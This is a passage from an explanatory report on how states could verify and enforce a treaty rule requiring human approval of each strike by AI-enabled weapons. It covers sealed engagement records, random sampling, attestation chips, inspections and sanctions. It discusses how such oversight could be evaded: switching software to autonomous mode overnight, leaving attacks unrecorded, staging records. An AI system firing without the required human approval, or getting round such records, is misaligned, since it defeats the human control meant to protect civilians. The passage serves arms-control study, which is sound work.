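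### Design, capability, settings and conduct

Reliable evidence about the battery can still mislead the neighbour if it concerns a different question from the one in dispute. The neighbour might obtain every item in the table below, and all of them could be genuine.

| Subject of the check | Evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Design: what the makers intended | A contract that specifies Approve only | Whether the software contains another mode |
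| Capability: what the weapon can do | A captured munition and control unit with code for Free | Whether any crew has permission to use it |
| Deployment settings: what a unit has orders to use | A standing order to use Approve | Whether the crew changed the setting during a fight |
| Conduct: what happened in one attack | Proof that the commander approved a particular strike | What happened in the other 11 strikes |

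The result of a strike is also poor evidence of which setting was in use, because a milk lorry destroyed under Free looks the same as one destroyed after the commander approved the strike by mistake.

Proof that the battery once attacked under Free would also prove that it was capable of doing so, but proof that it attacked under Approve would not show whether Free exists. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), the physicists Gubrud and Altmann call it "virtually impossible" to verify that software contains no autonomous option.

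The neighbour therefore needs to know which of the four subjects the treaty covers. The CCW group characterised autonomous weapons by capability, but a rule that a person must approve every attack concerns conduct. Finding the code for Free would show that the battery counts as an autonomous weapon system, but not that the government had broken the rule.

### Why an honest government might refuse inspectors

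The battery's government could let foreign experts read its code and test results, but it might refuse even if its crews had only ever used Approve. The code could show an enemy how the software recognises a launcher, and so how to disguise one. The test results would show whether the software performs badly in snow. If a munition breaks off whenever its last clear picture is more than 20 seconds old, an enemy who knew this could save a launcher by jamming the link just over 20 seconds before impact.

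Coe and Vaynman argue that this conflict between transparency and security is the main reason arms control is rare. An agreement has to let a state see enough to detect cheating, but not so much that it could use what it learns to win a war or an arms race. If no level of inspection does both, the states won't reach an agreement, even though both would be better off with one.

They set this out in a model in which one state might arm secretly while another watches. Ignoring a small discount for delay, the first state has no reason to cheat if

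[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other state notices an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the other state can offer for complying, G is what the first state gains by succeeding instead of facing punishment, and k is the cost of the attempt. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected gain.

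As an invented example, if S is 100, G is 500, k is 10 and λ is 10 percent, the watching state has to notice at least 33 percent of attempts to cheat. If cheating needs only a software change, k might fall to 0 and λ, the chance of success, might rise to 15 percent. The watching state would then have to notice at least 71 percent. If the government thinks any inspection able to catch more than half of attempts would expose too much, an agreement is possible in the first case but not in the second.

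The model may be too optimistic about the battery. It is based on the assumption that everyone learns at once when a state has succeeded in arming, since new strength helps in bargaining only if others know about it. But a government that used Free secretly could gain the military benefit while keeping the benefits of the treaty.

Coe and Vaynman find the same conflict in three historical settings. The arms races in those settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. Britain resisted inspections between the wars partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks were, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors, because Saddam feared that the United States would use their findings to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction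 as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

Their third setting, the Cold War, includes a successful inspection arrangement. In talks on intermediate-range missiles, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then decided it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. Negotiators later narrowed the inspections. At one factory, a sensor would reveal whether a departing missile was of the banned type without exposing the details of permitted ones. That worked because the two types differed physically, whereas the battery's munitions look the same when they leave the factory whether the crew will use Approve or Free.

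Even inspectors who only had to count warheads ran into this conflict. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) describes the rules under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. Inspectors who brought their own equipment had to send it, or copies of it, 30 days ahead. The host had eight hours to examine the equipment, could partly take it apart, and stored it between uses. To protect secrets, the treaty allowed only very limited measurements. Inspectors mostly checked that their neutron detectors responded to a test source, and did little to check the software for tampering.

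Better technology doesn't necessarily resolve the conflict. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that information that helps a state monitor an agreement can also give it a military advantage. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, adds that a government has to consider what future AI systems might extract from data it hands over today. He wants inspections to separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and to let the inspected state check what inspectors kept. However, Daley is writing about limits on training large AI models, which takes visible data centres and a lot of electricity, while switching the battery to Free takes neither.

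### Source code and training data

Turkey raised this concern on 4 September 2026, shortly before the CCW group adopted its final report. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate said for the record that nobody should read the report as requiring states to share "proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets". The delegate also said the report should not affect legitimate research, development and industrial activities.

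The UN Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems had never been close to requiring states to exchange their practices on legal reviews. Its December 2025 rolling text only encouraged them to do so voluntarily, and even then allowed for national security and commercial secrets. Turkey was guarding against provisions that a later treaty might base on the report.

Source code matters more than training data for checking whether a person approves each strike. Inspectors mainly need the part of the code that releases the weapon, and a government that refuses to show any code withholds that part too. Inspectors would lose little if the government kept the training data secret, because the examples from which the software learned show almost nothing about human approval. Those examples could, however, help an enemy choose its equipment. If it found 50,000 pictures of one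 launcher and 200 of another, it would know to send the second into battle, because the software would probably recognize it less reliably.

### Breakout

A government could also show inspectors everything, pass the inspection, and then change the software the next day. Lamberth and Scharre note that this is far quicker than building another missile or a uranium enrichment plant. They consider inspections a weak option until states can deal with such updates. Constant monitoring of the software might help, but an innocent update on the eve of a war could then look like cheating.

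This is the problem of breakout, a rapid switch to prohibited use of permitted equipment. If a treaty limited the government to 100 batteries, the government would have to build more to break the limit, and the neighbour would have months to notice. A rule on use gives no such warning, because the government could obey it for ten years and then break it in the first hour of a war with equipment it was always allowed to have.

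An army would gain more by switching from Approve to Free if it were short of people. At one candidate every 90 seconds, a crew using Approve could fire all 12 of its munitions in about 18 minutes if every candidate were a real launcher. Free would save some time, but not enough to change a war. An army with 10,000 munitions and only 50 crews would gain much more, because its crews could launch munitions without considering each target. A stockpile far larger than the crews could handle is therefore a warning sign that outsiders might detect, although the army may just be preparing for a long war.

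Gubrud and Altmann accept that switching to full autonomy could be as simple as changing a software setting, but argue that a weapon powerful enough to matter would first need extensive development and testing in its autonomous mode, which a government would find hard to hide. This is convincing for a swarm whose members have to coordinate, but less so for the battery, because permitted use provides much of the test data. Every time an operator refuses a lorry, the army learns of a mistake that Free would have made. After 10,000 candidates, the army would have a good estimate of how often the software is wrong, without having run any autonomous attacks.

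### How good the checking has to be

Many experts conclude that states can't verify limits on military AI. A US national commission on AI, which Altmann quotes, called arms control for AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable", though it also recommended looking for technical means of verification. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) argues that agreements to limit AI in nuclear weapons are unlikely because checking compliance would be daunting even with highly intrusive inspections. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies the work on transparency and security to AI in general and reaches a similar conclusion.

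Arms control agreements often lack verification. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 percent had no oversight. Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect some unmonitored rules, including the ban on blinding lasers. But armies would give up more under a rule on human approval than they did under the laser ban.

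The main reply to the sceptics is that they set the standard too high. Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defence whom Mittelsteadt quotes, wanted verification to catch any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively". Mittelsteadt adds that checks that fall short of this can still discourage cheating if a government can't be sure of escaping discovery. Coe and Vaynman's model also never requires perfect monitoring.

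Repeated cheating is risky even when each instance is hard to detect. Suppose each use of Free has a 5 percent chance of becoming public, through an intercepted signal, a wreck or a soldier who talks. If these chances are independent, a government that uses Free 50 times has a 92 percent chance of exposure. If it instead saves Free for the first day of a war and uses it in 50 places at once, exposure is just as likely but comes too late to prevent the attack. The reply therefore works much better against routine cheating than against breakout.

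Governments also have to agree on how much risk to accept, and engineers cannot decide that for them. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. Daley calls both numbers political judgements. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that rivals who expect deception sometimes accept intensive verification when changes such as a new leader or unrest at home create uncertainty.

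If the neighbour had similar batteries, it could at least respond to breakout by changing its own setting the same night. That would reduce what a government gains by cheating first, but a single false report of cheating could also lead both armies to stop requiring human approval within hours.

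## Methods for checking compliance

If a neighbour wrongly accuses a government of letting a battery attack without human approval, the government will want to show that its commander approved the strike. Gubrud and Altmann proposed in 2013 to check individual attacks afterwards, because a government can't prove that its software has no autonomous option. Their treaty would require a person to select every target and order every attack, except in some defences against incoming missiles and shells. Armies would have to keep evidence of each decision.

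### A sealed record of each attack

The evidence is an engagement record, a stored account of one engagement. For a strike by the battery, the procedure would run roughly like this:

1. The control vehicle stores the video and other data on the commander's screen, the commands that the console receives, and a second video of the commander's hands on the controls. It also stores codes that identify the commander and the operator. Each of them might carry a physical key, without which the weapon will not work.
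2. Right after the order to attack, a device in the vehicle calculates a cryptographic hash of the record. A hash is a short code that serves as a fingerprint of a file. With one common method it is always 64 characters long, whatever the length of the video. Changing a single bit of the record changes the hash, and nobody can reconstruct the video from it.
3. The device stores the hash with the time of the order. Gubrud and Altmann call this device a "glass box" because, unlike a black box, its design is open to everyone.
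4. The army keeps the record itself. A treaty body receives only the hashes and times, which its inspectors collect on visits or the army sends over a secure connection.
5. Later, the treaty body asks for the record of a particular strike and calculates the hash again. If the two hashes match, the army has handed over the record that it sealed on the day, and examiners can look at what the commander saw and did.

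If inspectors come twice a year, a hash may stay in the army's vehicle for six months, protected only by the box's resistance to tampering. A vehicle with a connection could send the hash immediately to the treaty body, which would then rely less on the box.

In the 2013 version, the treaty body could request a record only when it had enough evidence to suspect an illegal attack. Altmann's 2024 version, published on the national security website Lawfare, would also let it request records at random. Altmann argues that monitoring attacks live would help an enemy, so armed forces should hand over a record only when it no longer matters to the fighting. That might take months, but probably not much more than a year. Armed forces already record the attacks they make by remote control, so they would only have to add the hashing software and the boxes. Altmann expects the added cost to be negligible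 compared with the cost of the weapons, and sees political will as the main obstacle.

The battery would not need much storage. A minute of video at five megabits a second takes up about 38 megabytes, so two one-minute videos for each of 12 strikes would come to less than a gigabyte.

A second glass box, on the weapon, would record when the weapon fired. Immediately after the order, the console's box would send its hash to the weapon's box. If the weapon's box holds that hash, and the order came before the shot, the console was in contact with the weapon at the time.

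This works for a drone that fires a missile and flies home, but the battery's munitions destroy themselves and would destroy their boxes too. For such weapons, Altmann suggests sending the munition's data to the control station before the strike and calculating both hashes there. The treaty body would then lose an independent source, because all the evidence would come from one vehicle. If an enemy jammed the link after the commander's confirmation, the munition's last data would never arrive. Altmann acknowledges that somebody still has to work out the rules for such weapons.

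### What a matching hash proves

A matching hash proves that nobody changed the record after the box sealed it. Suppose a munition destroys a bus under Free, and a week later the army fakes a video of a commander approving the strike. The treaty body would hold no hash for that video, so the army could not pass it off as a record from the day of the strike.

A match does not prove that the record was true when the box sealed it. The commander in the video might be looking at a staged scene, or software might have sent the command while a person's hands rested on the controls. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command, and they aim for evidence that is hard to forge.

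The timing makes forgery harder, because a forger has to finish the false record before knowing how the strike will turn out. Examiners can then compare the record with evidence the army doesn't control, such as the weather, satellite images of the street and the position of the crater. Software that can generate convincing video in real time would weaken this protection.

If the record is genuine, examiners could see which setting the crew used and whether the commander watched the live video for the required 20 seconds or approved the attack after three. To show that, the record has to start when the target first appears on the screen, but Gubrud and Altmann's starts just before the person selects the target. They also propose recording only attacks, so examiners couldn't tell whether the commander ever refused a target. A treaty could require the army to seal records of refusals too.

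The scheme covers only weapons without a crew on board. It would require no record when a pilot bombs a target that software proposed, so it would leave many disputes about systems such as Lavender unsettled.

Anyone who stole the treaty body's database would see when and how often the army attacks, because a time is stored with each hash. Gubrud and Altmann write that a thief would find only "strings of gibberish", but that is true only of the hashes. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, suggest combining the hashes from a day or a week into one, which would commit the army to every record without revealing how many there were.

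Handing over a record raises a similar problem because examiners need the whole file to recalculate its hash. If the army blurs a secret detail, the hash will no longer match. The army could avoid this by hashing the parts of the file separately and handing over only the parts the examiners need.

Harack and colleagues find that this kind of record-keeping needs no speculative technology, but they question whether governments would let foreign examiners see what the records reveal about operations, personnel and equipment. Ideally, software would check the records and reveal only whether the army had complied. They expect this to be extremely difficult, partly because legal rules are hard to turn into code. A check that a person confirmed the target after watching 20 seconds of video would be much easier to program than a check that the attack was proportionate. This is another advantage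 of a treaty rule that requires approval of each attack over one that requires judgement suited to the context.

### How many records to check

Suppose a share p of an army's records shows a breach, and the treaty body picks n records at random. Each one is clean with probability 1 − p, so all n are clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one breach is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

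If 2 percent of the records show a breach, a random sample of 100 has about an 87 percent chance (1 − 0.98^100) of including at least one of them. The treaty body needs to sample 149 records to raise that chance to 95 percent.

| Share of records showing a breach | Chance that 100 records include one | Records needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | More than 99.9% | 29 |
| 2% | 87% | 149 |
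| 0.5% | 39% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 2,995 |

The formula assumes a large pool of records. In a smaller pool the chances are slightly better, for example 88 percent instead of 87 if the army has only 1,000 records. The number needed hardly changes as a war grows, so 149 records are enough for 5,000 attacks or 500,000. If each record takes two hours to examine, two people could examine all 149 in about a month.

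These figures also assume that examiners recognise every breach they see. If they recognise only half, a 2 percent breach rate is as hard to detect as a 1 percent rate with perfect examiners. A sample of 100 records then has a 63 percent chance of revealing at least one breach, and raising that chance to 95 percent requires 299 records.

The treaty body must pick the records after it has the hashes. Otherwise, an army that knew which attacks the examiners would look at could take care only with those. Harack and colleagues recommend the same order for checking computations in data centres.

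Records will also go missing for innocent reasons, such as an enemy destroying the control vehicle. If the treaty body ignores the gaps, a government can destroy incriminating records and claim they were lost. But counting every gap as a breach would punish an army for records it really did lose in combat. Keeping a second copy on a national server, where Altmann would also store the hashes, would prevent most innocent gaps.

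Random checks can detect repeated violations but usually miss isolated ones. If an army breaks the rule once in 5,000 attacks, a random sample of 149 attacks has a 3 percent chance of including the violation. A state that suspects a particular strike broke the rule therefore has to be able to request the record of that strike by place and time.

### Attacks that nobody recorded

Now suppose the army makes 1,000 attacks. It records 980 of them, all under Approve, and makes the other 20 under Free without recording them. Two percent of its attacks break the rule, but none of the recorded attacks does. In the formula p is therefore zero, and the treaty body would find no breach even if it examined all 980 records.

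Nuclear inspectors once had the same problem. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, the early inspection system concentrated on facilities that states had declared and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. The weapons programmes that used those undeclared facilities all came to light or ended before they produced a weapon. An undeclared attack is over within minutes, so inspectors have no comparable time to discover it.

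The treaty body needs a separate list of attacks to notice that a record is missing. The neighbour can supply part of one, because it knows where munitions have hit its own territory. If it can document 10 percent of the army's strikes well enough to demand the matching records, the chance that these include at least one of the 20 hidden attacks is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88 percent. At 2 percent, the chance falls to 33 percent.

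The neighbour would also have to show whose munition it was. In *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, Kallenborn (2025) recommends investing in the forensic study of wrecked drones, which may still contain flight logs, images and video. Investigators know the components and software of many commercial drones, but they rarely know those of military drones, which may also encrypt their data or self-destruct.

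A UN report alleged in 2021 that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers in Libya. The head of Turkey's defence industries denied that anyone had used the drone in this way, but acknowledged that Turkish systems could have the technology. If a treaty had required engagement records, investigators could at least have asked whoever operated the drone for the record.

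Inspectors can also count munitions. If a battery received 12, recorded seven strikes and reported one crash, four should be left. If inspectors find only two, the crew has to explain the other two. Gubrud and Altmann propose registering every remotely operated weapon with the treaty body, which would make this count possible. Counting suits a small stock of expensive weapons better than the war in Ukraine, where Kallenborn writes that both sides have fielded more than a million drones. An army that could not account for 1 percent of a million drones would have 10,000 unexplained.

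### Declarations and witnessed tests

The easiest addition is a declaration, in which the government could state how many batteries it has, which settings crews may use and which software version the batteries run. European states have exchanged such information about conventional weapons for decades. Altmann describes them sending each other photographs of every type of weapon and, for tanks, the gun's calibre and the unladen weight. Inspectors have no way to check a software setting that is as simple as weighing a tank.

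Declarations still help because other evidence can prove them false. If the government declares that its software has no Free setting and the neighbour finds one in a captured control unit, the declaration was false, whether or not any crew used the setting. Without such evidence, a declaration is the kind of measure that Wan and colleagues compare to pupils checking their own homework.

Witnessed tests produce evidence that doesn't depend on the government's word. Foreign inspectors could watch the trials required by the battery's contract, in which the crew does nothing or loses its link to the munitions, and every munition must not attack. The inspectors should choose the battery and the munitions so that the army can't prepare a special set. The trials would show the inspectors something about how the munitions behave under jamming. The army could limit what they learn by demonstrating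 only the approval step, against dummy targets.

A test does not cover software that the army installs afterwards. Inspectors could take a hash of the version they saw, and the treaty could require every engagement record to include the hash of the version in use. An examiner who samples a strike eight months later could then tell whether the crew was running the software that passed. This check works only if the battery records its software version correctly.

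### Control stations and links

Inspectors who visit the control vehicle can confirm that the glass boxes work and that nobody has bypassed them. They can also trace the path from the commander's button to the munition. Harack and colleagues describe a way to show that the AI on board a weapon has no access to the firing mechanism, although inspectors would have to repeat the demonstration for every weapon of that type.

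Even then, a program in the control vehicle could send the firing signal in the commander's place. The restriction would still be useful, because a munition that can't strike without a signal can't spend two hours finding and attacking targets with its data link off. The army would lose much of what makes Free attractive under jamming.

The radio link is a good place to check compliance because everything passes through it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) applies the same idea to data centres, focusing on the single connection between a group of AI computers and the outside world instead of inspecting each machine. A device on the battery's radio could similarly record hashes of all its traffic and show whether a command went out before each strike, but not who or what sent it.

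Inspecting the weapon's hardware would also reveal military secrets. An army could cover the sensors and show inspectors only the firing circuit, but the inspectors would then have to trust that nothing under the cover could fire the weapon by another route.

### Hardware that reports its own software

Some computer chips can report which software they are running, a process called attestation. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. The chip takes a hash of its software and signs the result with the key, which nobody is supposed to be able to extract. As *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) explains, an outsider can then check what is running and on which device without trusting the software. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, as an example, and cloud companies already use the technology commercially.

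If the battery's munitions had such chips, each could report that it was running the software version that passed the witnessed test. This attestation would identify the software but not show what it can do, so it can't replace the test.

The bigger difficulty is that the army being checked owns the hardware. Commercial attestation is meant to protect cloud customers from other customers and perhaps from the cloud company. Under a treaty, the chip would have to resist the army itself, which has laboratories and unlimited access to its own munitions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls the gap between commercial attestation and this standard "substantial" but narrowing. The *Summary* (2026) from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, also concludes that secure chips need better protection against tampering.

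In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider adding a security processor to AI chips, which could let states prove to each other that their drones require a human in the loop. They call the idea "still quite speculative" for military systems and list unanswered questions, including how to stop an army from replacing the chip with an unrestricted one when war breaks out, and how other states could check the installation without learning too much about the weapon.

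The need for updates also makes compliance harder to check. Harack and colleagues discuss hardware that would permanently tie one AI model to one device. This would prevent a secret change to Free, but it would also prevent the army from correcting a fault or adapting the model to a new enemy decoy.

Each side would also worry about who had made the chip. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a processor, and the device would lock itself if their outputs differed. Few armies would accept a weapon that a rival's component could lock. Harack and colleagues note that when the United States considered sharing technology to secure Pakistan's nuclear arsenal, Pakistan feared that the technology might let the United States block the use of the weapons. Paired processors would suit a glass box better than a weapon, because a glass box only keeps records and can't stop anything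 from firing.

### Data centres and weapons

Most recent research on verifying AI agreements is about data centres. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes computing hardware as one of the most promising places to check what AI developers do. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues set out six largely independent layers of checks, from security features in chips to interviews with staff. These checks are meant for projects that use thousands of chips for months, and the paper says that many of the technologies still need to be built or stress-tested.

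The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot system that checks AI computations by repeating them, according to its August 2026 post *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures.

Research on verifying AI compute is hard to apply to a weapons battery. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes a design that engineers could in principle build from off-the-shelf parts, but it needs guards, access controls and inspectors who check the wiring. A data centre can have all of these, but a munition leaves its base and is destroyed when used.

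Harack and colleagues think states can't verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, they rate the prospects of verification as "very limited" today and "limited" after the same effort. Altmann, by contrast, thinks after-the-fact records can provide an "adequate degree of certainty". The two assessments are closer than they sound, because Harack and colleagues also regard record-keeping as technically feasible. They put more weight on whether a government would ever open the records.

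*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check for themselves, and that AI has no equivalent. Hashing a file comes close in one respect, since any state can repeat the calculation and get the same answer, but a matching hash shows only that the file is unchanged.

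### Challenge inspections and whistleblowers

In a challenge inspection, one state demands that inspectors visit a site in another state at short notice. The crew could change the setting before the inspectors arrived, but it would be harder to replace missing munitions, alter hashes that the treaty body already holds, or get three soldiers to tell the same story in separate interviews. Inspectors should therefore check the munitions, the hashes and the soldiers' accounts.

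States may hesitate to use a power to demand inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections, but none had taken place as of 2021, according to Baker and colleagues. A demand amounts to a public accusation, and the accuser is embarrassed if inspectors find nothing. A hostile state might also demand inspections just to find out where weapon batteries are, so a treaty would probably have to limit the number of demands.

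Whistleblowers could also reveal attacks that nobody recorded. Gubrud and Altmann would legally require soldiers and citizens to refuse to take part in violations and to report them. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are.

The more people know about a violation, the more likely it is that someone will report it. If each person who knows has a 1 percent chance of reporting, the chance that at least one will do so is about 3 percent for a crew of three and 78 percent for fifty such crews. This assumes that their decisions are independent, which is unlikely because they would all fear the same punishment. A confidential channel to the treaty body and a safe country to move to would raise the odds of reporting more than a clause that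 makes it a duty.

Engagement records also make tips more useful. If a soldier reports that the crew used Free on a certain afternoon, the treaty body can ask for that afternoon's records instead of relying on the soldier's word or the government's.

| Method | What it reveals | Main cost | What it misses | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement records | What a person saw and did before a recorded strike | Examiners learn about operations | Unrecorded attacks and staged records | Hashing is routine. In 2024 Altmann listed the boxes as still needing development and tests. |
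| Declarations | What a government claims to have | Very little | False claims | States have long exchanged data on conventional weapons |
| Witnessed tests | Whether one version waits for approval | Clues to performance | Later software changes | States already observe manoeuvres. Testing the approval step is a proposal. |
| Inspecting stations and links | Whether boxes and firing circuits are as declared | Design secrets | A program that sends the command | Proposal for autonomous weapons |
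| Software attestation | Which version a device is running | New chips, and trust in their maker | What the software can do, and replaced chips | Commercial in data centres, speculative for weapons |
| Challenge inspections | Stocks, boxes and crews' accounts | Access to bases and political friction | The setting before inspectors arrived | Written into a treaty but unused as of 2021 |
| Whistleblower protection | Conduct that no device records | Risk to the person, and false reports | Violations that few people know about | Precedents exist |

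### A combination for the battery

A workable package for the battery would rely on the methods that need the least new technology. Suppose the battery's government and its neighbour agree on the following:

- Each government declares its batteries, numbers its munitions and deposits a hash of its approved software.
- Once a year, inspectors pick a battery and watch 300 trials with idle crews and broken links.
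- Every control vehicle has a glass box, and the army sends one combined code to the treaty body each day.
- After six months, the treaty body examines 149 records at random, plus any that the neighbour requests for a particular strike.
- Inspectors count the remaining munitions, and soldiers can report violations in confidence.

Attestation could come later, if the hardware becomes good enough. The governments also need to agree in advance on what happens when a record is missing or shows a breach.

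States could try much of this before they have a treaty. Altmann suggests that, as a confidence-building measure, a trusted intermediary could hold the hashes and confirm on request that a recording is authentic. Testing before a treaty has a precedent in the 1996 nuclear test ban. According to Daley, an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and trying out ideas that later went into its compliance checks. Daley doubts that there is that much time for AI and recommends short cycles of joint tests.

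Even this package requires more verification than states have recently accepted. Wan and colleagues count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

Suppose the two governments accept it anyway, and after a year the trials and all 149 records show no breaches, the munitions count matches the records and nobody has reported a violation. The neighbour can then be 95 percent confident that fewer than 2 percent of recorded attacks broke the rule. If there were 5,000 recorded attacks, almost 100 could still have broken it. The neighbour has weaker evidence that the army recorded every attack, because it has to rely on the munitions count, the strikes it could document itself and soldiers' willingness to talk.

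The neighbour has hardly any evidence about what the crews would do on the first day of a war, so the government could still break out of the treaty. If it installed Free one night and attacked at dawn, the glass boxes might show that no commander had approved the strikes, or the army might have disconnected them. Either way, the neighbour would get its proof only after the attack.

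## Making states comply

A neighbour that gets proof of cheating only after an attack can't prevent that attack, but it can still try to punish the cheating. Punishment could affect what the offending government does in the next crisis and what other governments expect to get away with. Suppose two states have accepted a rule that a person must approve every attack. During a border skirmish, one of the battery's munitions destroys a bus on the neighbour's side, and the neighbour suspects that the crew was using Free.

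### From a private question to withdrawal

Arms control treaties usually offer several responses, which become more drastic if the dispute continues. For the bus, they might go like this:

1. The neighbour consults the government in private. The government may answer that the commander confirmed the strike and mistook the bus for a launcher. That would be a terrible error and perhaps a violation of IHL, but it would not break the rule on approval.
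2. If the answer is unconvincing, the neighbour formally requests clarification. The Mine Ban Treaty, the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, gives an accused state 28 days to reply. Here the government could reply with the sealed engagement record of the strike.
3. If the record is missing or its hash doesn't match, the treaty's parties send a fact-finding team. The Mine Ban Treaty allows up to nine experts to arrive at 72 hours' notice and stay for 14 days. In this case they would count munitions and interview the crew.
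4. The treaty body publishes what the team found and what the government refused to show it.
5. Other states take countermeasures, such as stopping arms sales or suspending obligations they owe the government.
6. If the breaches continue, the neighbour withdraws from the treaty.

The parties need to decide beforehand what a missing record means. An army may lose one record in combat, but losing several is harder to excuse. If combat destroys 2 percent of records at random and a neighbour requests one record from each of three vehicles, the chance that all three were destroyed is 8 in a million.

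The neighbour's most obvious countermeasure is to switch its own batteries to Free, but the law may forbid that. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can normally suspend a treaty that another party has seriously breached, except for provisions that protect people in treaties of a humanitarian character. If the approval rule is there to protect civilians, the neighbour must keep it whatever the government does. If it is an arms limit, like a cap on missiles, the neighbour may suspend it. The drafters would have to choose between the humanitarian reading, which protects civilians better, and the arms-limit reading, which gives each state a stronger threat against cheating, and write down their choice.

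A state that leaves the CCW must give a year's notice, and if it is at war when the year ends, the treaty binds it until the fighting stops. The Mine Ban Treaty has a similar wartime rule but requires only six months' notice. A government that follows these procedures therefore gives its neighbours far more warning than one that installs Free overnight.

### When complying pays

Let B be the benefit of cheating, p the chance of detection and C the cost of being caught. A state gains by complying when

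B < p × C

Suppose the government values secret use of Free at 20, and the neighbour would detect it half the time. The penalty would then have to be greater than 40, in the same units, to deter secret use.

| Chance of detection | Penalty needed to outweigh a benefit of 20 |
|---|---|
| 5% | More than 400 |
| 10% | More than 200 |
| 25% | More than 80 |
| 50% | More than 40 |
| 95% | More than about 21 |

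Doubling the chance of detection deters as much as doubling the penalty. Better detection helps most where there is hardly any already. Going from 5 to 10 percent reduces the necessary penalty by more than ten times as much as going from 50 to 95 percent. Two states that can't agree on intrusive inspections could therefore still gain a lot from a few modest checks. Raising the penalty is harder because sanctions also hurt the states that impose them, and a government may not believe a threat that would be painful to carry out.

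A random check of 149 records has a 95 percent chance of finding a breach if 2 percent of the records show one, which seems to put the government in the bottom row. But the check misses attacks that nobody recorded, and detection leads to punishment only if somebody proves the breach and other states act on it. If the neighbour notices half of all breaches, can prove 60 percent of those, and persuades other states to respond half the time, the chance of punishment is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 15 percent, and the penalty would have to exceed 133.

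False accusations weaken deterrence too. Suppose an honest government has a chance q of punishment, for example because it really did lose its records. Complying then costs it q × C on average, and the condition becomes

B < (p − q) × C

If a state gains 20 units by cheating and has a 50 percent chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed 40 units to deter it. If honest states also have a 10 percent chance of being punished, the penalty must exceed 50. A treaty body that treats every gap in the records as a breach may catch more cheats, but it also gives honest governments less reason to stay honest.

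The benefit of cheating is also much higher in a war. If using Free might save an army from defeat, B could be 500 instead of 20. With a 50 percent chance of detection, the penalty would then have to exceed 1,000. Other states have little left to take away from a government that is fighting for survival and is perhaps already under sanctions.

States can also reduce the benefit of skipping human checks. They can exempt missile defence, where waiting for a person is most dangerous. They can add crews, because an army with enough crews to check every target gains little by skipping the checks. A state would also gain less if its neighbour could quickly make the same change and the law allowed that response.

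### Chemical, biological, mine and nuclear treaties

Four sets of rules show how these incentives have worked in practice.

| Treaty | What it required | How states checked it | What happened when states broke or left it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | No chemical weapons, and destruction of existing stocks | Declarations and routine inspections by a permanent organisation | Investigators blamed Syria for several attacks. The parties suspended its voting rights in 2021. |
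| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | No biological weapons | No inspections. States can consult or complain to the UN Security Council. | The Soviet Union ran a large secret programme, which Russia admitted in 1992 |
| Mine Ban Treaty (1997) | No anti-personnel mines, destruction of stocks and clearance of minefields | Annual reports, and fact-finding on request | Five European states withdrew in 2025 and 2026, and Ukraine announced a suspension |
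| New START (2010) | At most 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each for the United States and Russia | Data exchanges, notifications and up to 18 inspections a year | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the United States withheld data in return. The treaty expired in February 2026. |

Outsiders can sometimes establish who broke a rule on use even when the material is legal to own, as they have under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up its declared stocks, but its air force later dropped chlorine, which any country may keep for treating water. Investigators used samples, bomb fragments and witnesses to link particular attacks to Syrian aircraft. The neighbour's investigators would have less physical evidence, because a bus looks the same after an approved strike as after an unapproved one. They would need the engagement record to tell the two apart.

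The parties could punish Syria because the convention lets them decide by a two-thirds majority. In 2021 they voted 87 to 15 to suspend its voting rights, though this is a small penalty for using chemical weapons. In the Security Council, by contrast, Russia had used its veto in 2017 to end an earlier investigation. Under a CCW protocol that kept the practice of consensus, an accused government could block the finding against itself.

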